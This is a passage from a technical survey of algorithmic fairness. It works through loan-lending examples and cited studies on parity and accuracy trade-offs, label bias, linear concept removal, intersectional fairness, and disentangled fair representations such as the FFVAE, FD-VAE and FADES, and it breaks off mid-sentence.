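The overall error rate can also be low when one group's error rate is high. Zhao and Gordon point out that the bound counts both groups equally, regardless of size. If group 0 made up only 10% of applicants and the lender approved all middle codes, the overall error would be 3.6%, but 36% of the decisions in group 0 would be wrong.

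Most trained encoders only come close to parity, and for these Zhao and Gordon prove that the two groups' error rates sum to at least the base-rate difference minus the parity gap. A lender who accepts a gap of 0.10 lowers the minimum sum to 0.26 and the minimum average error to 0.13. A similar bound applies to every classifier that uses a given code. It replaces the parity gap with the total variation between the two groups' codes, which is the largest parity gap any classifier could produce from those codes.

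One test of the trade-off used the Adult dataset, in which 31.0% of the men and 11.3% of the women earn more than $50,000. An ordinary neural network misclassified 15.7% of people and had a parity gap of 0.189. Adding an adversary that tried to predict gender from the network's last hidden layer reduced the gap to 0.032 and raised the error only to 16.6%. With a penalty ten times as strong, the gap was 0.028 and the error 20.1%.

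These results are consistent with the theory, but the bound explains little of the increase in error. Perfect parity on Adult requires the two groups' error rates to sum to at least 0.197, and the ordinary network's already summed to 0.275. A classifier that already makes many errors may be able to approach parity by making different ones, so the bound matters most when Y is easy to predict.

On real data, noise in Y can make the best attainable trade-off worse than the bound, and this trade-off must be estimated. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) derives the sample sizes needed to estimate it. For demographic parity, the required sample size grows with the inverse square of the tolerated error, so halving the error takes about four times as many examples.

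### Equalized odds permits the perfect predictor

The conflict depends on the fairness criterion. As the first section showed, the perfect loan predictor violates parity but satisfies equalized odds. For codes, the condition corresponding to equalized odds is $z_Y \perp S \mid Y$, and a code equal to Y meets it.

Parity can in turn force the lender to violate equalized odds. If the lender approves a random half of the middle codes, every repayer in group 0 gets a loan, but 18 of the 68 repayers in group 1 do not. A reliable borrower in group 1 could reasonably object to this.

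The two criteria are hard to combine. If a predictor satisfies equalized odds, with a true positive rate TPR and a false positive rate FPR that are the same in both groups, its parity gap is

$$|\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}| \times \big|P(Y=1 \mid S=1) - P(Y=1 \mid S=0)\big|.$$

When base rates differ, the gap is zero only if the true positive rate equals the false positive rate. The predictor then approves repayers and defaulters at the same rate, so its decisions don't help tell them apart.

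When an imperfect predictor satisfies equalized odds, approved applicants in different groups can still repay at different rates. Suppose it approves 90% of repayers and 10% of defaulters in each group. About 95% of approved applicants in group 1 will repay, but only 81% in group 0, so approval is weaker evidence of repayment in group 0. Zhao and Gordon cite Chouldechova's theorem that no imperfect yes-or-no classifier can equalise both the odds and these repayment rates when base rates differ.

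A third criterion, accuracy parity, requires only equal error rates across groups. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) notes that a perfect predictor satisfies this criterion too. But accuracy parity counts refusing someone who would repay the same as approving someone who would default, so one group's errors could be mainly refusals and the other's mainly bad loans.

### When the recorded labels are biased

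All these error rates measure disagreement with the recorded Y. If the records are biased, a correct prediction can count as an error. *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2020) discusses an example from Reuben Binns in which lenders let men delay their repayments more often than women. Women who are just as good at repaying as men then end up with worse credit histories.

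Unequal treatment by lenders could have produced the loan table. Suppose that 50 applicants in each group are reliable, but lenders were lenient with group 1 and recorded 18 of its unreliable members as repayers, and were strict with group 0 and recorded 18 of its reliable members as defaulters. A predictor that identified exactly the reliable applicants would satisfy parity and make no real mistakes, but its measured error would be 18% in both groups, the minimum that Zhao and Gordon's bound allows.

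*Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) describes a study in which Wick and colleagues simulated fair labels for the test data and found that fairness and accuracy rose together. *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2019) builds a training method on this idea. It assumes that the unbiased labels would satisfy a criterion such as parity, and it reweights the examples so that a classifier learns those labels.

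Hertweck and colleagues distinguish biased measurement from what they call "life's bias", which affects people's actual abilities. For instance, women may have more difficulty repaying loans because they are more often single parents. In that case the repayment records are accurate, and the argument for parity has to be moral, such as that people should not be disadvantaged by circumstances they are not responsible for.

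Hertweck and colleagues give two counterexamples to the natural rule that parity should be required if and only if the groups have equal innate potential and the observed differences come from biased measurement or injustice. Even people who agree that a difference is unjust may therefore have good reason to disagree about parity.

There is also the practical objection that parity corrects how many people in each group get a loan, but not which people. In the example with 50 reliable applicants in each group, a predictor that follows the biased records has a true error of about 18%. A lender who achieves parity by approving a random half of the applicants with middle codes refuses many reliable members of group 1 and approves many unreliable members of group 0. If the codes depend only on the biased records, the true error rises to about 26%.

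Parity works better if other features can identify the reliable applicants. Blum and Stangl's *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) models data in which a disadvantaged group is under-represented and some of its positive labels have been changed to negative. Sharma and Deshpande's *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (2023) gives exact conditions under which the most accurate classifier that satisfies parity on the biased data is also the most accurate for the true labels.

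When the only bias is in the labels, their condition simplifies to

$$2r\nu(1-\delta) < 1-2\delta.$$

Here r is the disadvantaged group's share of the population, ν is the probability that a positive label in that group becomes negative, and δ is the probability that a true label differs from the best prediction. When the groups are the same size (r = 1/2) and δ = 0.1, imposing parity recovers the best classifier as long as fewer than about 89% of the disadvantaged group's positive labels have become negative.

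This tolerance arises because random label changes reduce the apparent reliability of everyone in the group but don't change how its members rank against each other. Parity in effect lowers the group's approval threshold, and the more reliable members still rank above it.

However, the result relies on strong assumptions. The classifier must be able to use S, the label changes must be random, and the true base rates must be equal. Sharma and Deshpande concede that real bias is more complicated than these models. If the true base rates differ, parity causes the loss of accuracy that Zhao and Gordon describe.

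Under the same assumptions, equal opportunity, which requires only equal true positive rates, leads to the same inequality. Blum and Stangl also found a case with under-represented groups where equal opportunity recovers the best classifier and parity does not. Equal opportunity can do this because randomly removing positive labels doesn't change the true positive rate. The people who keep a positive label are a random sample of those who deserve one.

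Other kinds of bias can distort any criterion that relies on labels. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) deliberately corrupted the labels for one subgroup of CelebA photographs. When corruption rose from 50% to 75%, the performance gap between subgroups fell from 11.4% to 10.0% on the corrupted labels but rose from 5.5% to 17.0% on clean labels. A developer who saw only the corrupted labels would have concluded that the model had become fairer.

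Biased labels can reduce accuracy as well. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), changing every positive label in the disadvantaged group lowered the balanced accuracy of logistic regression from 0.67 to 0.55 on COMPAS and from 0.77 to 0.73 on Adult with gender as S.

Correcting labels can change whether Y depends on S and how strongly, but any version of Y that still depends on S is subject to the same bound. The choice between parity and equalized odds therefore depends partly on where the difference in the records came from, and causal models are one way to investigate this.

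### What linear removal can save

Some methods aim for a weaker condition than independence. They edit a trained network's embeddings, which are its internal codes for texts or images, so that linear models can no longer predict S from them. This requires the edited embeddings to have zero covariance with S. The best-known method, LEACE, does this while changing the embeddings as little as possible.

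*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) adds a second requirement, that the covariance between the embedding and Y stay exactly the same. Its method, SPLICE, meets both requirements whenever the directions that covary with S and with Y do not coincide.

For example, suppose an embedding has two uncorrelated coordinates, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each with variance 1. S covaries only with $x_1$, while Y covaries with both in the ratio 0.6 to 0.8. A classifier trained before the edit uses the score $0.6x_1 + 0.8x_2$.

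| Method | Edited embedding | Score from the old classifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | $(x_1,\ x_2)$ | $0.6x_1 + 0.8x_2$ |
| LEACE | $(0,\ x_2)$ | $0.8x_2$ |
| SPLICE | $(0.75x_2,\ x_2)$ | $1.25x_2$ |

Both methods discard $x_1$. SPLICE restores the score's covariance with Y by scaling up what remains, but this adds no information. With either method, the score's correlation with Y, which does not depend on scale, is 20% lower than before.

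Holstege and colleagues prove a general version of this. If someone trains a new linear classifier on the edited embeddings without regularisation (a penalty on large weights), all methods that remove the same directions lead to the same predictions, so the loss depends only on which directions they remove.

SPLICE can still help when the classifier is frozen or when regularisation discourages large weights. In one experiment, the researchers removed gender from embeddings of short biographies and trained a regularised classifier to recognise professors. They tested it on data in which profession and gender were unrelated. The more strongly the two were correlated in the training data, the more accurate SPLICE was compared with LEACE.

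They also edited the last layer of Llama language models without retraining them. They wanted to stop the models from choosing "he" or "she" by stereotype (as with "plumber") while keeping factual cues (as with "waitress"). In Llama 2 7B, a one-unit increase in a profession's stereotype score originally multiplied the odds of "he" by 3.59. The multiplier was 0.85 after LEACE and 0.79 after SPLICE, where 1 means no effect. The multiplier for the factual score was 15.71 originally, 12.14 after LEACE and 24.27 after SPLICE. The increase after SPLICE may be another result of amplification. Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that SPLICE can distort embeddings and that they have no theory of when it should outperform LEACE.

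Linear removal can seem to escape the conflict between independence and accuracy because zero covariance is a much weaker condition than independence. Take the score $Y - 0.36S - 0.32$ for the loan applicants:

| | Repayers | Defaulters | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0.32 | −0.68 | 0 |
| Group 0 | 0.68 | −0.32 | 0 |

The groups have equal average scores, so the score has zero covariance with S, and a linear or logistic regression of S on the score shows no relationship. But a lender who approves everyone with a positive score approves exactly the repayers, which produces the full parity gap of 0.36. Anyone who looks up the four values can also identify each applicant's group with certainty, and the score keeps all the information about Y only because it keeps all this information about S.

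### Guarantees for every later classifier

A company that shares its codes may want proof that no user can produce a large parity gap from them. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, present a method, FRG, that lets the company choose both the largest acceptable gap and a confidence level. It works in three steps:

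1. The method trains an encoder, in their experiments a VAE, on most of the data and looks for one that seems likely to stay within the limit.
2. It trains an adversary to predict S from the codes, since the best such adversary produces the largest possible parity gap.
3. It uses held-out data to compute a confidence interval for the adversary's gap. If the whole interval is within the limit, it releases the encoder. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

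FRG does not test a second encoder on the same held-out data, because repeated attempts would eventually let an unfair one pass by chance.

At a 90% confidence level, at most 10% of runs should release an encoder that breaks the limit. Runs without a solution count as successes, so fewer than 90% of the released encoders could be fair. The guarantee does not cover whether the codes are useful.

Luo and colleagues tested FRG on three datasets, with 20 training runs for each setting. FRG stayed within the limit in at least 90% of runs and found a solution in at least 90%. Each of the six competing methods either broke the limit too often or gave less accurate predictions. Two failures in 20 runs amount to 10%, so the experiments can confirm the guarantee only roughly.

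Strict limits reduced predictive accuracy. On Adult, with a maximum gap of 0.035 and 99% confidence, the released codes allowed income predictions with an AUC of only 0.59. A more cautious search for encoders gave an AUC of 0.50, no better than chance, and a less cautious one found no solution.

Unequal base rates alone do not explain this loss. For a gap of 0.035 on Adult, Zhao and Gordon's bound requires the two groups' error rates to sum to at least 0.162, well below the total of 0.275 for their ordinary network. FRG also has to rule out a large gap for every possible classifier and leave a margin for sampling error, and its encoder may discard more information than necessary.

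The guarantee assumes that the data are independent samples from the population that will use the system, that the held-out sample is large, and that the adversary is optimal. The adversary's optimality is the hardest of these to check. Luo and colleagues tried to avoid that assumption by limiting mutual information, but the known inequality between mutual information and the parity gap is very loose. In an example they cite, a code with a gap of about 0.15 had mutual information of 0.035, but the inequality guarantees a gap that small only when mutual information is 0.0025 or less.

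## When there are more factors than the model has places for

The conflict in the last section holds even for an ideal encoder. Real models are also limited because their designers divide the code into a fixed number of parts, often one for the task and one for the sensitive attribute. The code has too few places if a feature belongs in both parts, if people have several sensitive attributes that depend on one another, if nobody has labelled an attribute that matters, or if the code has fewer coordinates than the data have factors.

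### A feature tied to both group and repayment

Suppose the lender in the loan example also knows whether each applicant has a permanent job. Call this R, with R = 1 for the half of applicants who have one. S equals R for 80% of applicants, and Y equals R for 80%. Among applicants with the same job status, group and repayment are unrelated.

| | Group 1, repays | Group 1, defaults | Group 0, repays | Group 0, defaults |
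|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent job (R = 1) | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| No permanent job (R = 0) | 4 | 16 | 16 | 64 |
| Total | 68 | 32 | 32 | 68 |

The totals are those of the original loan table. S and Y match when both agree with R or both disagree with it, which has probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. R therefore accounts for all of the dependence between group and repayment, or in symbols, $S \perp Y \mid R$. (The counts would be the same whether group membership affects who gets a permanent job or an earlier cause affects both.)

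Y is then a noisy copy of R. Let $N_Y$ be 1 for the 20% of applicants whose repayment does not match their job status, and 0 for the rest. R and $N_Y$ together determine Y, because Y equals R when $N_Y = 0$ and is the opposite of R when $N_Y = 1$. Similarly, let $N_S$ be 1 for the 20% whose group does not match their job status, and 0 for the rest. The data have three independent factors: R, $N_Y$ and $N_S$. $N_Y$ belongs in the task part and $N_S$ in the sensitive part, but R is relevant to both.

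| Where R goes | $z_Y$ | $z_S$ | Accuracy for Y from $z_Y$ | Accuracy for S from $z_Y$ | $I(z_Y;z_S)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task part | R, $N_Y$ | $N_S$ | 100% | 80% | 0 |
| Sensitive part | $N_Y$ | R, $N_S$ | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Both | R, $N_Y$ | R, $N_S$ | 100% | 80% | 1 bit |

With R in $z_Y$, guessing that people with permanent jobs belong to group 1 is right 80% of the time. The code carries 0.28 bits about the group, nearly three times as much as a code equal to Y. A classifier that approves everyone with a permanent job would approve 80% of group 1 and 20% of group 0, a parity gap of 0.60.

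When R is in $z_S$, deleting $z_S$ also removes job status. The remaining $N_Y$ shows whether an applicant's repayment fits their job status, but not what the status is, so it predicts Y no better than chance.

An independence penalty is zero for both of these codes, so it doesn't favor either. Rewarding $z_Y$ for predicting Y favors putting R in $z_Y$, while rewarding $z_S$ for predicting S favors putting R in $z_S$. Copying R into both parts satisfies both rewards, but the parts then share a full bit of information.

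The fair code in the second row is also much worse than it has to be. The three-valued code in the last section was independent of S too, and it allowed 82% of decisions to be correct. It did so by blending group and repayment into a single value. A model cannot do this if it puts each factor entirely in one part or the other.

The FFVAE can fail in a similar way even when R has no latent variable of its own. Suppose the features reveal all three factors, $z_S$ equals S, and $z_X$ contains $N_S$ and $N_Y$. Then S, $N_S$ and $N_Y$ are independent, $z_S$ records the group perfectly, and the decoder can recover R from S and $N_S$. The code therefore does well on reconstruction, the accuracy of $z_S$, and independence. But once a user deletes $z_S$, the rest of the code predicts repayment no better than chance. Nothing in training would reveal the problem, because training doesn't use Y.

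Baldness, Jang and Wang's example from the last section, is a real counterpart of R when hair colour is the target and sex is the sensitive attribute. If $z_Y$ records baldness, it reveals the sex of most bald people. If only $z_S$ records it, a user who deletes $z_S$ can no longer tell which people have no hair colour to predict. Baldness is more one-sided than R, though, because a bald head is strong evidence of a man but a full head of hair is only weak evidence of a woman.

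Moustaches cause the same difficulty. Jang and Wang encoded a photograph of a man with a moustache and gradually replaced the sensitive part of the code with a woman's. FFVAE and FairDisCo produced a woman with a moustache, so information about the moustache had evidently stayed outside the sensitive part. GVAE and the orthogonal-prior model of Sarhan and colleagues changed unrelated features such as background colour or hairstyle. The comparison shows that the problem occurs but not how often, because it follows one pair of faces and comes from the paper that proposes FADES, a competing method with a shared part.

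### Fair on each attribute, unfair on the pair

A person has many sensitive attributes, and a prediction can be fair with respect to each of them and still unfair to people with a particular combination. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) imagine a population in which race and gender are independent and each has two equally common values. A classifier approves exactly the Black men and the white women.

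| Approval rate | Men | Women | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Everyone | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If $S_1 = 1$ means Black and $S_2 = 1$ means female, the classifier computes the exclusive-or of the two attributes, written $S_1 \oplus S_2$, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Its predictions satisfy parity for race and for gender, yet the pair determines them completely:

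$$I(\hat{Y};S_1) = I(\hat{Y};S_2) = 0, \qquad I(\hat{Y};S_1,S_2) = 1 \text{ bit}.$$

Kearns and colleagues report that standard learning methods can produce similar violations on real data. Conversely, as *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (2025) notes, parity across all combinations guarantees parity for each attribute, because a group's approval rate is a weighted average of its subgroups' rates.

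Molina and Loiseau (2022), in *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness*, show when checking each attribute separately is enough to limit unfairness across combinations of attributes. They measure unfairness by the logarithm of the ratio between two groups' chances of receiving a given prediction. If the attributes are mutually independent, both overall and among people who receive the same prediction, the worst log-ratio between any two subgroups is at most the sum of the worst log-ratios for the separate attributes. For example, if the ratio never exceeds 1.2 for race or for gender, it cannot exceed 1.44 for any combination of the two.

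The exclusive-or classifier breaks the second condition because race determines gender among the people it approves. Molina and Loiseau concede that real data almost never meet both conditions, and they prove a weaker bound with an extra term for dependence between the attributes. Checking every subgroup directly soon becomes impractical, since ten yes-or-no attributes define 1,024 subgroups and a dataset may contain nobody from some of them.

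A latent code can contain the same kind of hidden information. Creager and colleagues want the FFVAE's $z_X$ to be independent of each coordinate of $z_S$, and those coordinates to be independent of each other. Pairwise independence alone would allow $z_X$ to equal $S_1 \oplus S_2$. Their penalty is stricter because it uses total correlation, which measures dependence among all the parts jointly and is one bit in this case.

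The strict penalty also asks the sensitive attributes to be independent of one another. It is the sum of two quantities:

$$TC(z_X, z_{S,1}, z_{S,2}, \dots) = I(z_X;z_S) + TC(z_S).$$

The first is the information that $z_X$ shares with the whole sensitive part, which should be zero for parity. The second is the dependence among the sensitive coordinates. If each coordinate records its attribute accurately, it is at least as large as the total correlation of the attributes. Two attributes as dependent as S and Y in the loan table therefore add at least 0.096 bits to the penalty, even if $z_X$ contains no sensitive information. The encoder can reduce this penalty only by making one of the coordinates less accurate. The decoder still needs the missing information to rebuild x, so training favors moving some of it into $z_X$.

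The second quantity is useful to a bank that wants to delete some sensitive coordinates and keep others, but not to one that always deletes the whole of $z_S$. If the older applicants are more often women, for instance, an age coordinate left in the code carries some information about sex.

### The FFVAE on neighbourhoods and faces

Creager and colleagues tested the FFVAE on Communities and Crime, a table of about 120 statistics for each of 1,994 US neighbourhoods. The target was the number of violent crimes per head. The three sensitive attributes were the percentage of residents who are Black, the average income of Black residents, and the percentage of residents who do not speak English well. These attributes were somewhat correlated, and the researchers remark that the literature on disentanglement contains little guidance for that case.

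The FFVAE was generally more accurate than the baselines, but not for every combination of attributes. Creager and colleagues attribute its advantage to the labels it used in training. FactorVAE tended to be the best of the baselines, which they take as a sign that independent coordinates help with fairness. The dataset is small for studying combinations. Even if three yes-or-no attributes divided it evenly, each of the eight combinations would contain only about 250 neighbourhoods, and the researchers had to set some aside for testing.

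Kearns and colleagues ran a more demanding test of subgroup fairness on the same dataset. They considered 18 protected attributes and every group that a threshold on a weighted sum of those attributes can define. Their classifiers had roughly equal false positive rates across these groups and still made useful predictions. However, their method trains a classifier for a single task rather than a representation that can be reused for many tasks.

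The experiment on CelebA, which has more than 200,000 photographs, used the labels Chubby, Eyeglasses and Male as sensitive attributes and HeavyMakeup as the target. The sensitive attributes depend only weakly on each other but strongly on other features of the photographs. Creager and colleagues measured parity for 15 group definitions, three using a single attribute and 12 combining two, such as men without glasses.

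Neither the FFVAE nor the β-VAE was better in every case. For men without glasses, the FFVAE was more accurate at every size of parity gap. For some other groups, such as people who are neither chubby nor wearing glasses, none of its solutions had a small gap. The paper does not explain this, but correlated attributes may have contributed. To protect this group, a user deletes the coordinates for Chubby and Eyeglasses but keeps the one for Male, which is very useful for predicting makeup. If chubbiness or glasses are more common among men, predictions that rely on sex will still differ between this group and everyone else.

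The researchers trained the makeup classifiers on fresh random draws from the encoder, and this choice also affected the results. Classifiers trained on the encoder's mean outputs were more accurate but had very unfavourable parity gaps. Part of the apparent fairness therefore came from noise, and a company that stored only the means would lose it. Creager and colleagues conclude that no model performed robustly across all possible subgroups on the real data.

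### An attribute that nobody labelled

The FFVAE can reserve a coordinate only for an attribute labelled in the training data. If religion or disability is not labelled, any information about it goes into $z_X$ with everything else. The penalty reduces this information only to the extent that the unlabelled attribute correlates with a labelled one.

In the loan example, suppose the lender has labels for age but none for S, and age is unrelated to group, job status and repayment. An encoder can remove age perfectly and still store R in $z_X$. A later classifier can then have a parity gap of 0.60 between the groups, and an audit for age won't detect it. Locatello and colleagues' argument about unrecorded attributes doesn't apply here, because S and Y are dependent.

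Protecting one attribute can also reduce fairness for another. Chen, Sarro and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes*, applied 11 fairness methods to one attribute at a time and measured the effect on a second attribute that the methods ignored. They used five datasets, four types of classifier and three measures of fairness. Fairness for the ignored attribute declined in 57.5% of the scenarios on average, and in 88.3% for the worst method.

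The average is weaker evidence of harm than the size of the changes, because a method that changed the second attribute's fairness at random would reduce it about half the time. In 29.1% of scenarios, the decline was both statistically significant and large. None of the methods divides a latent code into parts. The one most similar to the encoders in this field is adversarial debiasing, which applies an adversary to a classifier's output. It reduced fairness for the ignored attribute in 64.2% of scenarios, and in 40.0% the effect was large.

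Reject option classification, one of the worst methods, shows how the harm can arise. It changes uncertain decisions in favour of the disadvantaged group. Suppose it is applied only to sex, in a population where women and non-white people are at a disadvantage. Many uncertain cases are white women and non-white men, who each belong to one advantaged and one disadvantaged group. The method approves more of the white women and refuses more of the non-white men, which narrows the gap between the sexes but widens the gap between races.

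Chen and colleagues also found that the harm was less common where the two attributes were more positively correlated. This evidence is weak because it comes from ten tasks with correlations between −0.07 and 0.10. When they gave the methods both attributes, accuracy fell by 2.4% on average, compared with 2.1% for one attribute. The F1-score, which combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of positive cases found, fell by 1.7%, compared with 0.8%. Labels for both attributes did not guarantee fairness to groups defined by combinations of them. Adversarial debiasing reduced the largest disparity between these subgroups in only 36.7% of scenarios, while a simple method that reweights the training examples did so in 90.0%.

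### Too few latent dimensions, or too many

Even with complete labels, a code may have too few coordinates for all the factors. In the loan example, suppose $z_X$ can hold only one yes-or-no value and the independence penalty is weak. Job status affects many features of an application, so an encoder that has to rebuild those features may well keep R and drop $N_Y$. The most accurate way to predict repayment from $z_X$ is then to approve everyone with a permanent job.

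| Prediction | Accuracy | Parity gap | Repayers approved, group 1 | Repayers approved, group 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From R and $N_Y$ | 100% | 0.36 | 100% | 100% |
| From R alone | 80% | 0.60 | 94% | 50% |

The smaller code is less accurate and less fair. It has lost the information that distinguishes individuals from the typical person with their job status. This most harms the reliable applicants in group 0, half of whom have no permanent job.

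This example is about fairness, but the research on the number of dimensions is about disentanglement, and the studies below did not measure a parity gap. Definitions of disentanglement usually assume that the code has at least one coordinate for each factor. *Disentangling Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) considers this unrealistic, because a code for real data is more likely to summarize a process with far more factors than the code has coordinates.

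*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) studies a method that trains an encoder without labels and pushes its codes towards a standard Gaussian. In an experiment where the code had fewer dimensions than there were true factors, the share of the factors' variance that could be recovered from the code was close to the ratio of dimensions to factors. A code with four dimensions for eight factors would thus retain about half the variance. The code retained an undistorted copy of a lower-dimensional slice of the factor space. Such a slice need not line up with individual factors, so a user could not assume that the sensitive ones had been dropped.

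Common measures of disentanglement may fail to reveal such a loss. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) constructed codes that kept some factors perfectly and left out the rest. The mean correlation coefficient, a popular score that pairs each coordinate with one factor, was a perfect 1.0 even when only one factor remained, because factors without a matching coordinate don't count toward it. The paper's overview reports a perfect DCI score after nine of ten factors were lost, but its detailed results describe a steady decline. A company could therefore get an excellent score for a code that no longer distinguishes the reliable applicants in group 0.

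The obvious remedy is a longer latent code. *Weakly Supervised Disentangled Generative Causal Representation Learning* (2020) recommends at least as many dimensions as there are factors, labelled or not. Since the number of factors is usually unknown, the method uses a large number of dimensions, assigns the first ones to the labelled factors and leaves the rest for whatever else the decoder needs. This helps with reconstruction but leaves any unlabelled sensitive attribute somewhere among the remaining dimensions.

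Too many dimensions can also cause mixing. The most relevant theory is in *Toward the Identifiability of Comparative Deep Generative Models* (Lopez, Huetter and colleagues, 2024), which also divides the code into two blocks. Its model compares a target dataset, such as cells with an altered gene, with a background dataset of ordinary cells. One block describes variation shared by both datasets, and the "salient" block describes variation found only in the target data. Lopez and colleagues prove that the two blocks are identifiable if the function that generates the observations is continuous, invertible and piecewise linear, and if each block has the right number of dimensions. The proof doesn't apply if either number is wrong, though they show that the blocks still separate when the whole model is linear.

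The experiment used simulated data with five true factors in each block. The score in the table is highest when each part of the code matches its own block and contains no information about the other. The second training method balances the two datasets' objectives instead of simply adding them.

| Dimensions in the salient part | Ordinary training | Balanced training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (correct) | 0.83 | 0.85 |
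| 7 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| 15 | 0.58 | 0.70 |

The decline came mainly from shared factors leaking into the salient part. With ten dimensions and ordinary training, a penalty on dependence between the parts raised the score from 0.66 to 0.76, but a penalty four times as strong lowered it to 0.32. Penalizing dependence therefore partly made up for having the wrong number of dimensions, but only at a well-chosen strength.

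If we treat the salient part as the counterpart of $z_S$, these results suggest that an oversized $z_S$ would encode task information, which a user would lose by deleting $z_S$. The FFVAE limits this risk by giving each attribute a single coordinate. The comparison is only an analogy, because the simulated factors were independent and none was a sensitive attribute.

An encoder may also use fewer dimensions than its designers provide. *Revisiting Factorizing Aggregated Posterior in Learning Disentangled Representations* (2020) reports that two common ways of estimating total correlation from small batches give lower values when some coordinates are inactive. A model can therefore reduce its penalty by shutting coordinates down, whether or not the remaining ones are independent. The paper notes that this may help if the code was too long. If the code was already too short, shutting coordinates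 down would remove still more of the information that sets individuals apart from their group.

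## Adding a shared code and asking only for conditional independence

A code with only a task part and a sensitive part has no good place for job status R, which helps predict both repayment and group. Several methods therefore add a third part, $z_R$, for shared information. For the loan applicants, the natural assignment is $z_R = R$, $z_Y = N_Y$ and $z_S = N_S$. The parts are then independent, and nothing is lost as long as the classifiers for repayment and group can both use $z_R$. The designers can therefore require just conditional independence, meaning that the predictions of repayment and group are unrelated once $z_R$ is known.

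Somebody still has to decide which parts the later classifier receives.

| Classifier's input | Accuracy for Y | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|
| $z_Y$ | 50% | 0 |
| $z_Y$ and $z_R$ | 100% | 0.36 |

Predictions made without $z_R$ satisfy parity but are no better than chance, while those made with it are perfect but have the full parity gap of the data. The shared part moves the choice between accuracy and parity from training the encoder to using it. A bank may find this convenient because it can choose differently for each task, but it still has to trade accuracy against parity. The earlier three-valued code reached 82% accuracy at parity, which is better than the first row.

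### Three parts and a re-encoding step

In 2021, Park, Hwang and colleagues, in *Learning Disentangled Representation for Fair Facial Attribute Classification via Fairness-aware Information Alignment*, presented FD-VAE, a VAE whose code has the parts $z_Y$, $z_S$ and $z_R$, with 20 coordinates each. Its objective adds three things to that of an ordinary VAE:

- a penalty on total correlation between the three parts, which an adversary estimates from shuffled codes as in the FFVAE
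- two classifiers that predict Y from $z_Y$ and S from $z_S$
- two adversaries that look for S in $z_Y$ and for Y in $z_S$.

No classifier or adversary takes $z_R$ as input. Information about both Y and S is penalized in $z_Y$ and in $z_S$, but the decoder needs it to rebuild the image, so it should end up in $z_R$. *README*, the 2020 preprint on the same model, acknowledges that training shapes $z_R$ only indirectly. The method does not yet use conditional independence, because the adversaries push $z_Y$ to be unconditionally independent of S.

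For the later task, Park and colleagues discard $z_S$ and pass $z_R$ through one more layer. They train this layer against an adversary trained to recover S from its output. They then add this output to $z_Y$ and train the final classifier on the sum.

They tested each component on CelebA, with attractiveness as the target and sex as S. The equalized-odds gap in the table is the average of the differences in true positive and true negative rates.

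| Model | Classifier's input | Accuracy | Equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| FFVAE | $z_X$ | 62.2% | 16.6 points |
| Two parts, with classifiers and adversaries | $z_Y$ | 64.1% | 5.7 points |
| Three parts | $z_Y$ | 60.3% | 2.1 points |
| Three parts | $z_Y$ and $z_R$ | 67.1% | 20.8 points |
| Three parts | $z_Y$ and re-encoded $z_R$ | 64.1% | 4.9 points |

The third and fourth rows show the same trade-off as the loan example. Leaving out $z_R$ gives the smallest gap and the lowest accuracy, while including it gives the highest accuracy and a gap larger than the FFVAE's. Re-encoding falls in between. The model in the second row has no shared part, yet it reaches the same accuracy as the full method with a gap only 0.8 points larger. Most of the improvement over the FFVAE therefore came from the classifiers and adversaries.

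A separate test confirms that $z_R$ held shared information. Using $z_R$ alone, attractiveness could be predicted with 67.2% accuracy and sex with 68.9%, better than with either of the other parts. The part meant for sex, $z_S$, predicted sex with only 67.3% accuracy.

Re-encoding cannot remove the conflict in the loan data, because R is a single yes-or-no value and any output that still depends on it also reveals something about the group. The layer can only add noise. If it flips R for a quarter of applicants, the classifier has 75% accuracy and a parity gap of 0.18. A predictor that uses both group and repayment could have the same gap with 91% accuracy.

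Some of the fairest face classifiers were also close to useless. Park and colleagues predicted whether people in UTKFace, a collection of face photographs, were under 35. They reduced the odds gap between the sexes from 29.8 points with a plain VAE to 2.9, but accuracy on the balanced test set fell from 60.7% to 54.1%, and guessing gives 50%. In *README*, a classifier for wavy hair found only 3.8% of the men and 17.2% of the women who had it.

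### The four codes of FADES

Jang and Wang kept the three parts in FADES and added $z_X$ for everything unrelated to Y or S, such as the background of a photograph. They also made conditional independence a training objective. With z for the whole code, training minimises

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(x \mid z) + \log p(Y \mid z_Y,z_R) + \log p(S \mid z_S,z_R)\big] + D_{KL}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big) + \lambda_{CMI} L_{CMI} + \lambda_{TC} L_{TC} + \beta L_{reg}.$$

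The expectation contains the reconstruction term and two classification terms. The classifier for Y receives $z_Y$ and $z_R$, and the classifier for S receives $z_S$ and $z_R$, so both can use the shared information. The divergence is the usual VAE penalty. $L_{TC}$ is the total correlation among $z_Y$, $z_S$ and $z_R$, and the other two terms are new.

The first new term is the conditional mutual information between predictions and labels:

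$$L_{CMI} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[I(\hat{Y};S \mid z_R) + I(\hat{S};Y \mid z_R)\big].$$

It is zero when the group adds no information about the prediction of Y beyond what $z_R$ provides, and likewise with Y and S exchanged. It does not penalize dependence that runs through $z_R$. Jang and Wang use the true labels inside each term because this makes training more stable.

To estimate the first half, they write it as a difference between two uncertainties,

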